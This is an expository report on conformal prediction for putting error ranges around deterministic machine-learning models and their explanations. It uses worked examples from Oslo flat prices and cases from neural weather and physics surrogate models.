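# Conformal prediction for uncertainty in deterministic models and their explanations

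## What uncertainty does a deterministic model leave out?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting error ranges around the output of a machine-learning model. It measures a trained model's errors on cases held back from training and uses them to set the width of an interval around each new prediction. Much of its appeal is that it works with models that produce no error range of their own.

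A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer fits to past cases, each with recorded inputs (features) and a known outcome. The fitted model is deterministic if it returns the same single prediction for the same input, with no measure of uncertainty. The fitting itself may still involve chance. A random forest, for instance, averages many decision trees grown on random draws of the data, but once fitted it gives the same prediction for the same input every time. Models that predict a label often add a percentage to it, which can mislead. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows an image-recognition network that mislabelled two pictures, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

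### What one house price hides

Banks and property companies use such models to value homes they cannot inspect one by one. Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, studied 26,362 sales of flats in Oslo from 2016 and 2017. The average flat measured 66 square metres and sold for 4.28 million kroner. Suppose a model trained on such sales values a flat like this at 4.3 million kroner, and it sells for 4.75 million.

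Part of that miss is noise in the outcome. Two flats with identical records can sell for different prices because the bidding went differently or it rained on the day of the open house. Hjort and colleagues point out that the records also tend to lack the floor plan and the standard of the interior, and without those facts a model cannot separate their effects from luck. The amount of noise therefore depends on what the records include. Adding a column for the condition of the kitchen would reduce it, but adding more sales with the same columns would not.

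Limited training data adds a second error. A different batch of 26,000 sales would have produced a slightly different model and a slightly different predicted price for this flat. This error shrinks as the training set grows, but error from a model of the wrong form does not. For example, if each extra square metre adds less to the price of a large flat than to that of a small one, a straight line from size to price will be off for very small and very large flats, however many sales are used to fit it.

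Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the noise aleatoric uncertainty and group the other two errors as epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more knowledge could remove. Their account amounts to a sum. Let $f^*(x)$ be the average price of all flats with the recorded features $x$, $h^*(x)$ the prediction of the best possible model of the chosen form, and $\hat h(x)$ the prediction of the model actually fitted. For a sale price $y$,

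$$y-\hat h(x) = \underbrace{(y-f^*(x))}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f^*(x)-h^*(x))}_{\text{wrong form}} + \underbrace{(h^*(x)-\hat h(x))}_{\text{limited data}}.$$

If $f^*(x)$ were 4.5 million and $h^*(x)$ were 4.45 million, the error of 0.45 million would split into 0.25 million from noise, 0.05 million from the wrong model form and 0.15 million from limited data. For a real flat, an analyst knows only the price of 4.75 million and the prediction of 4.3 million. These give the total error, which conformal prediction uses, but not its parts.

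In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured some of the uncertainty that a deterministic model leaves out. They built a synthetic population from the records of 1,022 women with ovarian tumours, drew training samples from it, and fitted a model to each sample. They then used every model to estimate the risk of cancer for the same 100 real patients. With samples of 400, the middle 95% of the estimates for one patient spanned 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With samples of 10,000, the span fell to 0.04, as expected of error from limited data.

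They then also varied the modelling method, how the tumour was measured, how missing values were handled, and which hospital supplied the data, giving 594 combinations and 59,400 models. With 10,000 training cases, the average span was now 0.39, and for one patient it was 0.99. A doctor normally has only one of these models and sees a single prediction from it. The spans reflect differences between hospitals as well as modelling choices, so they don't isolate the effect of a model having the wrong form. But the models' average ability to rank patients with cancer above patients without it barely changed throughout, so a good overall score is weak evidence that the prediction for any one patient is reliable.

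### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

The natural fix is to report a range, but people often confuse two kinds. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome of one new case, such as the price this flat will sell for, with a stated probability. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as the average price of all flats with the same recorded features. For example, after thousands of rolls of a fair die, the confidence interval for the average roll is narrow and close to 3.5, but the prediction interval for the next roll still runs from 1 to 6.

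In ordinary linear regression the two differ by a single term. Course notes from McGill University set the formulas side by side, and for one new case they reduce to

$$\text{confidence: } \hat y \pm t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{h}, \qquad \text{prediction: } \hat y \pm t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+h}.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted value, $\hat\sigma$ the estimated standard deviation of the noise, $t$ a multiplier that depends on the chosen probability, and $h$ a number that gets smaller as data accumulate near the new case. The extra 1 accounts for the noise. If $\hat\sigma$ is 0.5 million kroner, $h$ is 0.01 and $t$ is 2, the confidence interval reaches 0.1 million kroner either side of the estimate and the prediction interval about 1 million. Giving a seller the confidence interval instead of the prediction interval would therefore give them a range about ten times too narrow. Both formulas also assume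 that the relationship is a straight line, an assumption that users of random forests have chosen not to make.

Coverage is the probability that an interval contains the quantity it is meant to contain. For a prediction interval $C(X)$ with a target of 90%, the requirement is

$$P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 0.9.$$

The 90% describes how often intervals made in the same way contain the sale price. Once the flat has sold, its own interval either contains the price or does not. Width matters as well as coverage, because a range from zero to infinity contains every price. A range with no stated coverage is hard to test. According to *What is a Zestimate?*, the American property company Zillow shows an estimated sales range beside the single value from its neural network, and describes the range as the prices for which the home "could reasonably sell", a description that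 gives no probability.

The two kinds of interval also differ in how they can be checked, which matters a good deal for explanations. Anyone can check prediction intervals by waiting for the flats to sell and counting how many prices fall inside. Nobody can observe the average price of all conceivable flats with the same features, so a confidence interval has to rest on assumptions or on a simulation in which the researcher knows the true average.

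### Attributions and partial dependence curves

An explanation method takes a fitted model and summarises how its predictions depend on the features. A model small enough to work by hand is

$$f(a,b) = 3a + b,$$

where both inputs average 0 over the data. At $a=2$, $b=1$ it predicts 7. A feature attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to a prediction, and here the obvious answer is 6 for $a$ and 1 for $b$.

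The Shapley value gives that answer, and extends it to models where nothing is obvious. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. Applied to a model, it starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, records how far the prediction moves at each step, and averages a feature's movements over all orders in which the features can come. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, write it for $M$ features as

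$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,M\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big).$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of other features, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the features in $S$ stay fixed at their values for this case and the rest vary. In the small model, $v$ is 0 when neither feature is fixed, 6 when only $a$ is fixed, 1 when only $b$ is fixed, and 7 when both are. Feature $a$ adds 6 and $b$ adds 1, whichever is fixed first.

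The order in which features are added starts to matter when they interact. If we add a term $ab$ to the model and keep $a$ and $b$ independent, the prediction rises to 9. Now $a$ adds 6 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7. The same calculation gives $b$ a value of 2, which splits the interaction evenly between the two features.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized this approach under the name SHAP. SHAP is now a family of methods that compute feature attributions as Shapley values of a model's prediction. The attributions always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution is the feature's coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, which gives $3\times(2-0)=6$ and $1\times(1-0)=1$.

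The phrase "the rest vary" has more than one meaning. The common software lets the unknown features vary as they do in the whole data set, regardless of the known ones, while other software accounts for the correlation between them. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are correlated so that, when one is known, the other is on average half its value. Knowing that $a=2$ then suggests that $b=1$, and the second approach gives attributions of 5.75 and 1.25 for the same model and input. Jullum and colleagues prefer this approach because the first feeds the model implausible combinations of features. The formula also needs $v$ for $2^M$ sets of features, which is over a million when $M$ is 20, so software often reduces the computation by sampling the sets and returning an approximation.

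Partial dependence describes a feature over its whole range instead of at one case. It is the model's average prediction when one feature is set to a chosen value in every case. scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, the manual page of a widely used Python library, gives the definition and the usual way to compute it from $n$ cases:

$$\mathrm{pd}(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_C)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x_S, x_C^{(i)}\big),$$

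with $x_S$ the chosen value and $x_C^{(i)}$ the other features of case $i$. In the small model, setting $a$ to 2 everywhere and leaving each case its own $b$ gives an average of 6, because the $b$ values cancel. Repeating this for other values of $a$ traces the line $3a$. The method creates cases that may not exist. The Oslo flats range from 12 to 343 square metres and have up to eight bedrooms, so a partial dependence curve for size would include the predicted price of eight bedrooms in 12 square metres.

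An individual conditional expectation curve is the partial dependence calculation for a single case, without the averaging, so the added term $ab$ would show up as lines of different slopes while the partial dependence stayed at $3a$. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects for correlated features. This method adds up the small changes in prediction along a feature's range, using at each point only cases that lie near it. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, define permutation importance as the rise in a model's prediction error after shuffling one feature's values among the cases.

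### The usual sources of error bars

Most older alternatives to conformal prediction replace the single model with many. An ensemble is a set of separately trained models, often neural networks with different random starting weights, and the spread of their predictions serves as the error bar. The bootstrap samples new training sets from the original, with replacement, and refits the model on each. A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution over its parameters and updates it with the data. Parameters drawn from the updated distribution then produce many predictions for one input.

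Ensembles require training several models, and the bootstrap also requires the original training data. Bayesian methods require a prior distribution and a probability model for the noise, and usually an approximation for large networks. None of these methods helps a hospital that has bought a finished model and cannot retrain it.

The spread describes uncertainty about the average outcome for a given input, so it is not a prediction interval, which must also account for the noise in individual outcomes. In its regression experiments, *Ribbon* (2026), a paper on scalable uncertainty estimates, adds random noise to every draw, with a variance estimated from the model's errors on its own training data. This is reasonable for an inflexible model but risky for a flexible one, which can fit its training data so closely that those errors understate the noise.

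The spread can also be small where the models are wrong, so agreement among models trained alike is weak evidence that they are right. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble on artificial data whose true curve was hard to learn on one side, where there was almost no noise. Regularization, which keeps a network from overfitting, biased the models in the same way on that side. Their spread therefore stayed small, and the error inflated the ensemble's estimate of the noise instead.

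### Explanations without error bars

Anything that makes a prediction uncertain can also make its explanation uncertain. Suppose a different training sample had produced $2.8a + 1.1b$ instead of $3a + b$. The attributions at the same input would be 5.6 and 1.1, and the partial dependence of $a$ would have a slope of 2.8. Tree models can be more sensitive than this. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues note that small changes to the training data can substantially alter a tree and its attributions. *φ-Table* (2025), a paper on statistical summaries of SHAP, adds two more sources of variation, the sample of background cases and the choice of cases to explain.

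Researchers have begun to compute confidence intervals for explanations. Golchian and Wright refit a model about 15 times on resampled data and compute an interval from the resulting explanations. The resampled sets overlap, so the refits resemble one another more than refits on fresh data would. In their simulations, intervals that did not correct for this generally contained the right value too rarely. Their intervals are for an average over refitted models. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), which concerns a property of the true relation between features and outcome, still described confidence intervals for the average size of a feature's SHAP value as missing from the literature.

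Most explanations are still reported without any measure of uncertainty. For example, scikit-learn's partial dependence function returns a grid of feature values and the average prediction at each one, with no error range. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) lists ignoring uncertainty as a common mistake, and gives the example of a feature that has no effect but gets a sizeable Shapley value by chance in a small data set.

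## How does conformal prediction turn past errors into an interval?

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, does not change the fitted model. It requires only the model and a calibration set of held-out cases with known answers. The hospital that bought its model could use a few hundred of its own past patients.

For a model that predicts a number, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a procedure that comes down to four steps:

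1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in it changes from here on.
2. Run it on the $n$ calibration cases and compute each absolute error, $S_i = |Y_i - \hat f(X_i)|$.
3. Choose the share of misses to accept, $\alpha$, which is 0.1 for 90% coverage. Sort the errors and take the $k$-th smallest, with $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error $\hat q$.
4. For each new case, report the interval from $\hat f(X) - \hat q$ to $\hat f(X) + \hat q$.

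Suppose a valuation model for Oslo flats misses the sale prices of 19 calibration flats by these amounts, in thousands of kroner and already sorted:

20, 40, 50, 70, 90, 110, 130, 160, 180, 210, 240, 270, 310, 350, 400, 460, 530, 620, 900.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, and the 18th smallest error is 620,000 kroner. The flat that the model values at 4.3 million therefore gets an interval from 3.68 to 4.92 million, which contains its eventual price of 4.75 million. The interval would be the same if the largest error were 9 million instead of 900,000, because only its rank matters.

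All other flats get the same margin of 620,000 kroner, whether they are studios or penthouses. This report later covers versions whose interval width depends on the input.

### The extra one in the formula

For 90% coverage with 10 calibration cases, the formula gives $k = \lceil 0.9 \times 11 \rceil = 10$, so the margin is the largest of the ten errors. A new error falls below it 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. The ninth smallest error would cover 90% of the calibration errors, but a new error falls below it only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time. This finite-sample correction becomes negligible as the number of calibration cases grows. With 1,000 cases, it moves the choice from the 900th smallest error to the 901st.

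With 8 calibration cases, the correction gives $k = \lceil 0.9 \times 9 \rceil = 9$, but there are only eight errors. By convention $\hat q$ is then infinite, so every interval runs from minus infinity to infinity. These intervals are useless but correct. If $\hat q$ were the largest of the eight errors, a new error would exceed it 1 time in 9, which is more than the 10% of misses allowed. A finite interval requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration cases, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

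### Why the interval has the right coverage

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the property that the joint distribution of the cases does not change when their order does. Write $Z_i$ for the features and outcome of case $i$, with the new case as number $n+1$. The cases are exchangeable if, for every reordering $\sigma$,

$$(Z_1, \ldots, Z_{n+1}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(n+1)}),$$

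where the sign in the middle means "has the same distribution as". Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. So are cases dealt from a shuffled list, although these are not independent, because each card dealt changes what remains in the pack. Prices that climb from month to month break the property, with consequences that a later section takes up.

Let $S_{n+1}$ be the model's error on the new flat, which is unknown until the flat sells. The interval contains the price exactly when $S_{n+1} \le \hat q$. Because the model is frozen, the same function maps each case to its error, so exchangeable cases give exchangeable errors.

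Now sort all $n+1$ errors together, and assume for the moment that no two are equal. The new error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, since nothing distinguishes the new flat from the others except its place in the order. It is below the $k$-th smallest calibration error exactly when its rank is $k$ or lower. Therefore

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) = P(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

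In the example there are 20 possible ranks and 18 of them put the price inside the interval, which gives exactly 90%.

The same equation limits how far coverage can overshoot. Rounding up adds less than 1 to $k$, so it adds less than $1/(n+1)$ to the coverage:

$$1-\alpha \le P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \le 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. The intervals are therefore no wider than this model's errors require, although a more accurate model could have narrower ones.

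When errors are tied, the lower bound on coverage still holds, but coverage can exceed the upper bound. Suppose a model predicts the number of bedrooms and gets it exactly right for 95% of flats. With a large calibration set, $\hat q$ will almost certainly be zero, and the interval will be a single number that is right 95% of the time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the errors removes the ties.

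### Bad models and borrowed models

The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate. A model that predicts a price of 4.3 million kroner for every flat in Oslo would still get 90% coverage, but its intervals would be wide because its errors would be large.

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, tested this on simulated data with 100 cases and 10 features. They fitted an ordinary linear regression, including to data that a straight line describes badly, and compared split conformal intervals with the classical prediction intervals. They aimed for 90% coverage and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

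| Simulated data | Split conformal coverage | Average width | Classical coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relationship, normal noise | 90.5% | 3.8 | 90.0% | 3.5 |
| Nonlinear relationship, frequent extreme noise | 89.8% | 7.4 | 93.3% | 8.7 |
| Linear relationship, extreme noise that varies with the inputs | 89.6% | 24.9 | 94.3% | 33.9 |

The classical interval is slightly narrower where its assumptions hold, partly because it uses all 100 cases to fit the line, while the split method sets aside half of them for calibration. In the other two settings, the classical interval's coverage is above the target and its intervals are wider. The conformal intervals keep their coverage in all three settings, but when the predictions are poor they can be too wide to be of much use, as with the width of 24.9.

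The training data can also come from somewhere else. A company could take a model trained on sales in Bergen, calibrate it on flats in Oslo and use it in Oslo. Only the calibration cases and the new cases have to be exchangeable with one another, given the model. If flats in Oslo differ from those in Bergen, the model will make larger errors in Oslo, and the calibration set will include those errors.

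The company cannot calibrate on the training cases, because a flexible model's errors on them can be misleadingly small. At the extreme, a model that memorises every training price has no training error and would get intervals of zero width. Lei and colleagues warn that intervals based on training errors can have coverage far below the target. A subtler version of the same mistake is to try twenty models on the calibration set, keep the one with the smallest errors, and then calibrate it on those same cases. The calibration cases are then no longer exchangeable with the new case, because only the calibration cases were used to choose the model.

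### How much depends on the calibration set

The 90% is marginal coverage, or coverage averaged over all cases and calibration samples. An analyst has only one calibration sample. If its 19 flats happen to be easy to value, $\hat q$ will be too small, and the analyst will use the same $\hat q$ for every later flat.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how large this effect is. For any size of error, consider the share of all flats on which the model makes a smaller one. If the calibration flats are independent draws and no errors tie, their shares are $n$ random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage that this calibration set delivers is the $k$-th smallest of those numbers, which follows a known distribution:

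$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid \text{calibration set}\big) \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

Its mean is $k/(n+1)$, the same figure as in the rank proof, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}}.$$

For a 90% target this gives:

| Calibration cases | $k$ | Mean coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 90.0% | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points |
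| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points |

With 19 calibration cases, about one calibration set in twelve gives intervals that contain fewer than 80% of future prices. With 1,000 cases, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about that many for most purposes. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) emphasizes that the usual guarantee fixes only the mean of the coverage distribution. The Beta formula requires a stronger assumption than exchangeability and can fail when the calibration cases depend on one another.

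A user who wants more than good average coverage can set a higher target. Suppose a company has $n = 1{,}000$ calibration cases and wants at least 90% coverage from 95% of the calibration sets it might have drawn. Vovk's rule, which works for any distribution of errors, reduces $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{-\ln\delta/(2n)}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of drawing a calibration set that gives less than the desired coverage. With $\delta = 0.05$, the target becomes 93.9%. The exact Beta formula is less cautious and requires a target of only 91.6%.

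This variation matters when checking an implementation, because an observed coverage of 88% may be due to chance. The test set adds further variation. With 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation of the observed coverage is 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 from the calibration set alone. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) ran this kind of check on synthetic data, plotting observed coverage against calibration set size and counting how many results fell within the middle 90% of the Beta distribution.

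### Other scores and sets of labels

The rank proof needs one number per case, and the number does not have to be an absolute error. A nonconformity score $s(x,y)$ is a number saying how badly a case fits the model's prediction, with larger values for a worse fit. The general recipe computes the score of every calibration case, takes the $k$-th smallest as $\hat q$, and returns every outcome whose score is no larger:

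$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}.$$

The score determines the shape of this set. If flats tend to sell for more than the model predicts, an analyst might want more room above the prediction than below. Halving only the errors for prices above the prediction gives an interval from $\hat f(x) - \hat q$ to $\hat f(x) + 2\hat q$. If the score is the smaller of two models' errors, the set is a band around each model's prediction, and it may not be a single interval because the bands may not touch. Coverage is at least 90% whichever score the analyst picks, as long as the choice does not depend on the calibration cases.

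For a model that predicts labels, conformal prediction produces a prediction set, a list of labels meant to include the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates use an image classifier that gives each label a percentage, and score each calibration image as 1 minus the percentage for its correct label. If $\hat q$ is 0.75, the prediction set for a new image contains every label with at least 25%. If the model gives 90% to "fox squirrel", that is the only label in the set. If it gives 45% to "fox squirrel", 30% to "grey squirrel" and less than 25% to everything else, the set contains both squirrels. When no label reaches 25%, the set is empty, which is hard to act on but does mark the image as unusual.

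The percentages do not have to be accurate, because the calibration step uses them only to rank how well labels fit, but accurate percentages make the sets more useful. If the scores were random noise, each label, including the right one, would have about a 90% chance of getting into the set, so with ten labels to choose from, the set would contain about nine.

The method also doesn't correct confident mistakes. The network in the first section gave 83% to the wrong label, "typewriter keyboard". Its prediction set would have contained only that label, because no other label could reach the 25% cutoff. The image would count among the 10% of misses.

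### Refitting for every possible answer

Split conformal prediction uses some cases for training and others for calibration, which is wasteful when data are scarce. Full conformal prediction uses every case for both. For each candidate value $y$ of the new outcome, it adds the new case to the data with that value, refits the model on all $n+1$ cases, and checks whether the new case's error is unusually large compared with the others.

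The check is a p-value, the share of cases, counting the new one, whose errors are at least as large as the new case's:

$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i^y \ge S_{n+1}^y\}}{n+1}.$$

The superscript is a reminder that all the errors depend on the candidate. The prediction set keeps each candidate with $p(y) > \alpha$.

A simple model that predicts the average price for every flat is enough to show the procedure. Suppose four flats sold for 3, 4, 5 and 6 million, and the target is 80%. Adding a candidate of 8 million moves the average to 5.2 million. The candidate's error is then 2.8 million, the largest of the five, so $p = 1/5$ and the candidate is rejected. A candidate of 7 million gives an average of 5 million and an error of 2 million, which ties with the error of the cheapest flat, so $p = 2/5$ and the candidate stays. Testing the remaining values gives an interval from 2 to 7 million.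 Split conformal prediction, with two of these flats for training and two for calibration, would return an infinite interval.

The rank argument applies again because, when the candidate is the true price, the new flat is one of $n+1$ cases used to fit the model, so its error is equally likely to take any rank. This requires the fitting procedure to give the same model whatever order the cases come in. Split conformal prediction does not need this condition, because its model does not depend on the calibration cases or the candidate. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the split method as the special case of full conformal prediction in which the score ignores those cases.

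Full conformal prediction is slow because each new case requires a refit for every candidate value, in practice for a grid of them. Lei and colleagues compared it with the split version in simulations with 500 cases and 490 features, using ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients to cope with many features. The full version took about a thousand times as long and gave intervals of almost the same average width, 3.35 against 3.38 for the split version. Using all the data helped more in the small problem with 100 cases, where the widths were 3.5 for the full version and 3.8 for the split version when the relationship was linear and the noise normal. Cross-conformal prediction and the jackknife+ are compromises that use all the data with far fewer refits.

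Splitting also adds randomness, because a different random split would give a different interval. One way to try to reduce this is to make several splits and keep only the overlap of their intervals, but each interval then needs a stricter target to preserve the guarantee, $1-\alpha/N$ for $N$ splits. Lei and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions and with enough data, the overlap is wider than the interval from a single split, so they recommend splitting once.

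Someone who has bought a model cannot use full conformal prediction on it, because the method requires both the training data and a way to refit the model.

### How the method developed

Full conformal prediction came first. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) wanted to measure confidence in the predictions of support-vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary fixed by a small number of cases, called support vectors. They tested this on telling handwritten 2s from 7s. For each new digit, they fitted the machine twice, once with the digit labelled "2" and once labelled "7".

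Suppose the new digit is a support vector when it is labelled "7", and only 5% of all the cases are support vectors. If "7" were correct, the new digit would be no more likely than any other case to be among that 5%. The label "7" is therefore implausible, and the prediction "2" gets a confidence of 95%. The authors compared the chance of a wrong prediction at this confidence level to the chance of winning £20 with a £1 ticket in a fair lottery.

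Gammerman and colleagues trained on 800 digits and tested on 100. Choosing the label with the higher confidence led to five mistakes and one undecided case, while the ordinary support-vector machine made one mistake. They decided to keep the machine's predictions and use their procedure only for the confidence. Split conformal prediction similarly leaves the predictions to an existing model. By 1999 Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders had moved from lottery payoffs to p-values based on ranks.

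The split version followed in 2002. In *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues set out to avoid restarting every calculation for each new case. Their algorithm follows the four steps above, with the absolute error as its score. They proved its coverage by imagining that the calibration and new cases arrive first as an unordered collection and then in a random order. The training set can come from anywhere because it stays fixed throughout the proof.

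Papadopoulos and colleagues tried the method on 506 Boston house values between \$5,000 and \$50,000, using 99 cases for calibration and 25 for testing in each of 100 random splits. With 99 calibration cases, $n+1$ is 100, so targets of 90%, 95% and 99% need no rounding. With three variants of ridge regression, the 90% intervals had median widths of \$9,500 to \$9,900 and contained 93.6% to 97.7% of the test values. Papadopoulos and colleagues took this as confirmation that the method works. The results support the lower bound but do not match the exact formula. Without ties, average coverage should be very close to 90%, and over 100 splits chance would rarely move it by more than a percentage point or two.

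Samuel Wilks introduced tolerance regions, which are ranges meant to contain a stated share of a population, in 1941. Vovk showed that the variation between calibration sets follows from results on these regions. Angelopoulos and Bates date the term "conformal predictor" to 1 December 2003, when Glenn Shafer coined it while writing a book on the method with Vovk and Gammerman.

Lei and colleagues helped bring conformal prediction to a wider audience in statistics with a paper released in 2016 and published in 2018. They wrote that the split method "seems to have been overlooked", showed that it works with essentially any regression method, and released software for it. The lower bound on coverage was already standard, and they added the upper bound. For the split method, their upper bound is $1-\alpha+2/(n+2)$ because their $n$ counts both the training and calibration halves of the data.

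## How cheap is it, and does it work on real deterministic models?

In split conformal prediction, the user runs the finished model once on each calibration case and sorts the errors. A laptop sorts a thousand numbers in under a millisecond, so running the model takes nearly all the time. After that, each interval requires one subtraction and one addition.

Conformal prediction also requires calibration cases with known answers. Someone who trains their own model has to withhold these cases from training, which can make the model less accurate, while someone who buys a finished model has to collect them.

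An ensemble of $M$ models, a common alternative for neural networks, has a different bill:

| | Split conformal prediction | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Models to train and store | 1 | $M$ |
| Model runs before first use | $n$ | none |
| Model runs per prediction | 1 | $M$ |
| Labelled cases withheld from training | $n$ | none |
| Guaranteed coverage | yes, for exchangeable cases | no |

Compared with an ensemble of five networks, the conformal method needs four fewer runs per prediction, so after 250 predictions it has saved as many runs as it used on 1,000 calibration cases. It also avoids training four more networks. Chin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, makes a similar comparison for networks that imitate physics simulations, and notes that an ensemble of five needs five times the storage.

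Conformal prediction loses some of its computational advantage if the width of the interval has to depend on the input. Chin gets such widths from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run and uses the spread of the results as an error bar, so each prediction again takes many runs.

### Weather over the Nordic region

*Valid Error Bars for Neural Weather Models using Conformal Prediction* (Gopakumar, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of the method on a large model. The network, Hi-LAM, forecasts 17 variables, such as temperature and wind, on a grid of 238 × 268 points at 19 time steps up to 57 hours ahead. Each forecast therefore contains 20.6 million numbers, none with an error range.

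The network was calibrated on forecasts from September 2021 and tested on those from September 2022, the same month, to avoid seasonal differences. Each of the 20.6 million positions had its own margin, computed from the calibration errors at that position. Averaged over all positions, the intervals contained 91.09% of the test values, against a target of 90%.

A second version of the network outputs a standard deviation with each prediction. Before calibration, its 90% intervals contained only 74.62% of the values. Calibration raised this to 91.08%. The calibrated intervals had an average width of 0.96 in standardized units, compared with 1.13 for the deterministic version.

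Solar radiation shows where the extra width comes from. It is close to zero at night and easy to predict, but a 33-hour-ahead forecast can fall in the day or the night, depending on when it starts. The deterministic version uses one margin per cell for both, so its night-time intervals are far too wide, while the second version's are very narrow.

The study measured the 91% against forecasts from MEPS, the physics-based regional forecasting system that the network learned to imitate. The intervals therefore describe what MEPS would have forecast and don't account for errors in MEPS itself. The average includes billions of comparisons, but they all come from the weather of one September, so they are much weaker evidence than billions of independent comparisons would be.

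A smaller doubt is that the calibration month, September 2021, falls within the period covered by the training and validation forecasts. *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Hierarchical Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives that period as April 2021 to June 2022. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction*, a larger study that repeats the Nordic results, skipped the first three days of September because training forecasts from late August ran into them. This implies that the rest of the month was not training data. If the developers used it to choose between versions of the network, the errors from that month may still be slightly too small, though the coverage a year later shows no sign of that.

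The computing took little time. *Graph-based Neural Weather Prediction for Limited Area Modeling* (2023) reports that one 57-hour Hi-LAM forecast takes 1.5 seconds on a single data-centre graphics processor. The data set holds 6,069 forecasts from two years, or about eight a day, so the calibration month would contain roughly 220 if they are evenly spread. Running the network on all of them would take five or six minutes. In the larger study, calibration took 229 seconds on a laptop.

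An ensemble of 25 such runs would take 38 seconds per forecast instead of 1.5, which a weather service could easily handle. *Diffusion-LAM* (2025) uses ensembles of 5 and 25 members on the same Nordic data, although each of its forecasts needs several passes through the network. An ensemble provides complete scenarios, such as a storm that passes north in some members and south in others. Separate intervals for each cell cannot show this, as Gopakumar and colleagues acknowledge. But an ensemble may need calibration too. *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Hierarchical Graph Neural Networks* found that every model it tested on the Nordic data had too little spread for the size of its errors.

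### Surrogates for physics simulations

A surrogate is a fast model trained to imitate a slow simulation. In their larger study, which appeared in a journal in 2026, Gopakumar and colleagues calibrated surrogates for several differential equations, for plasma in fusion devices and for global weather. These are some of the results for deterministic models, with absolute error as the score and a target of 90%:

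| Task | Outputs per prediction | Coverage | Average width | Calibration time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson equation, one dimension | 32 | 90.1% | 0.002 | 0.003 seconds |
| Convection and diffusion | 2,000 | 92.6% | 0.266 | 8 seconds |
| Waves at half the training speed | 65,340 | 89.2% | 0.330 | 34 seconds |
| Simulated plasma | 1,348,320 | 90.2% | 0.039 | 6 minutes |
| Camera images of plasma | 2,867,200 | 91.3% | 0.131 | 5 minutes |
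| Global weather | 12,777,600 | 90.0% | 1.34 | 6 minutes |

The simulated plasma data run from −1 to 1, so a width of 0.039 is about 2% of the range. The weather widths are in standardized units and are not comparable with the others.

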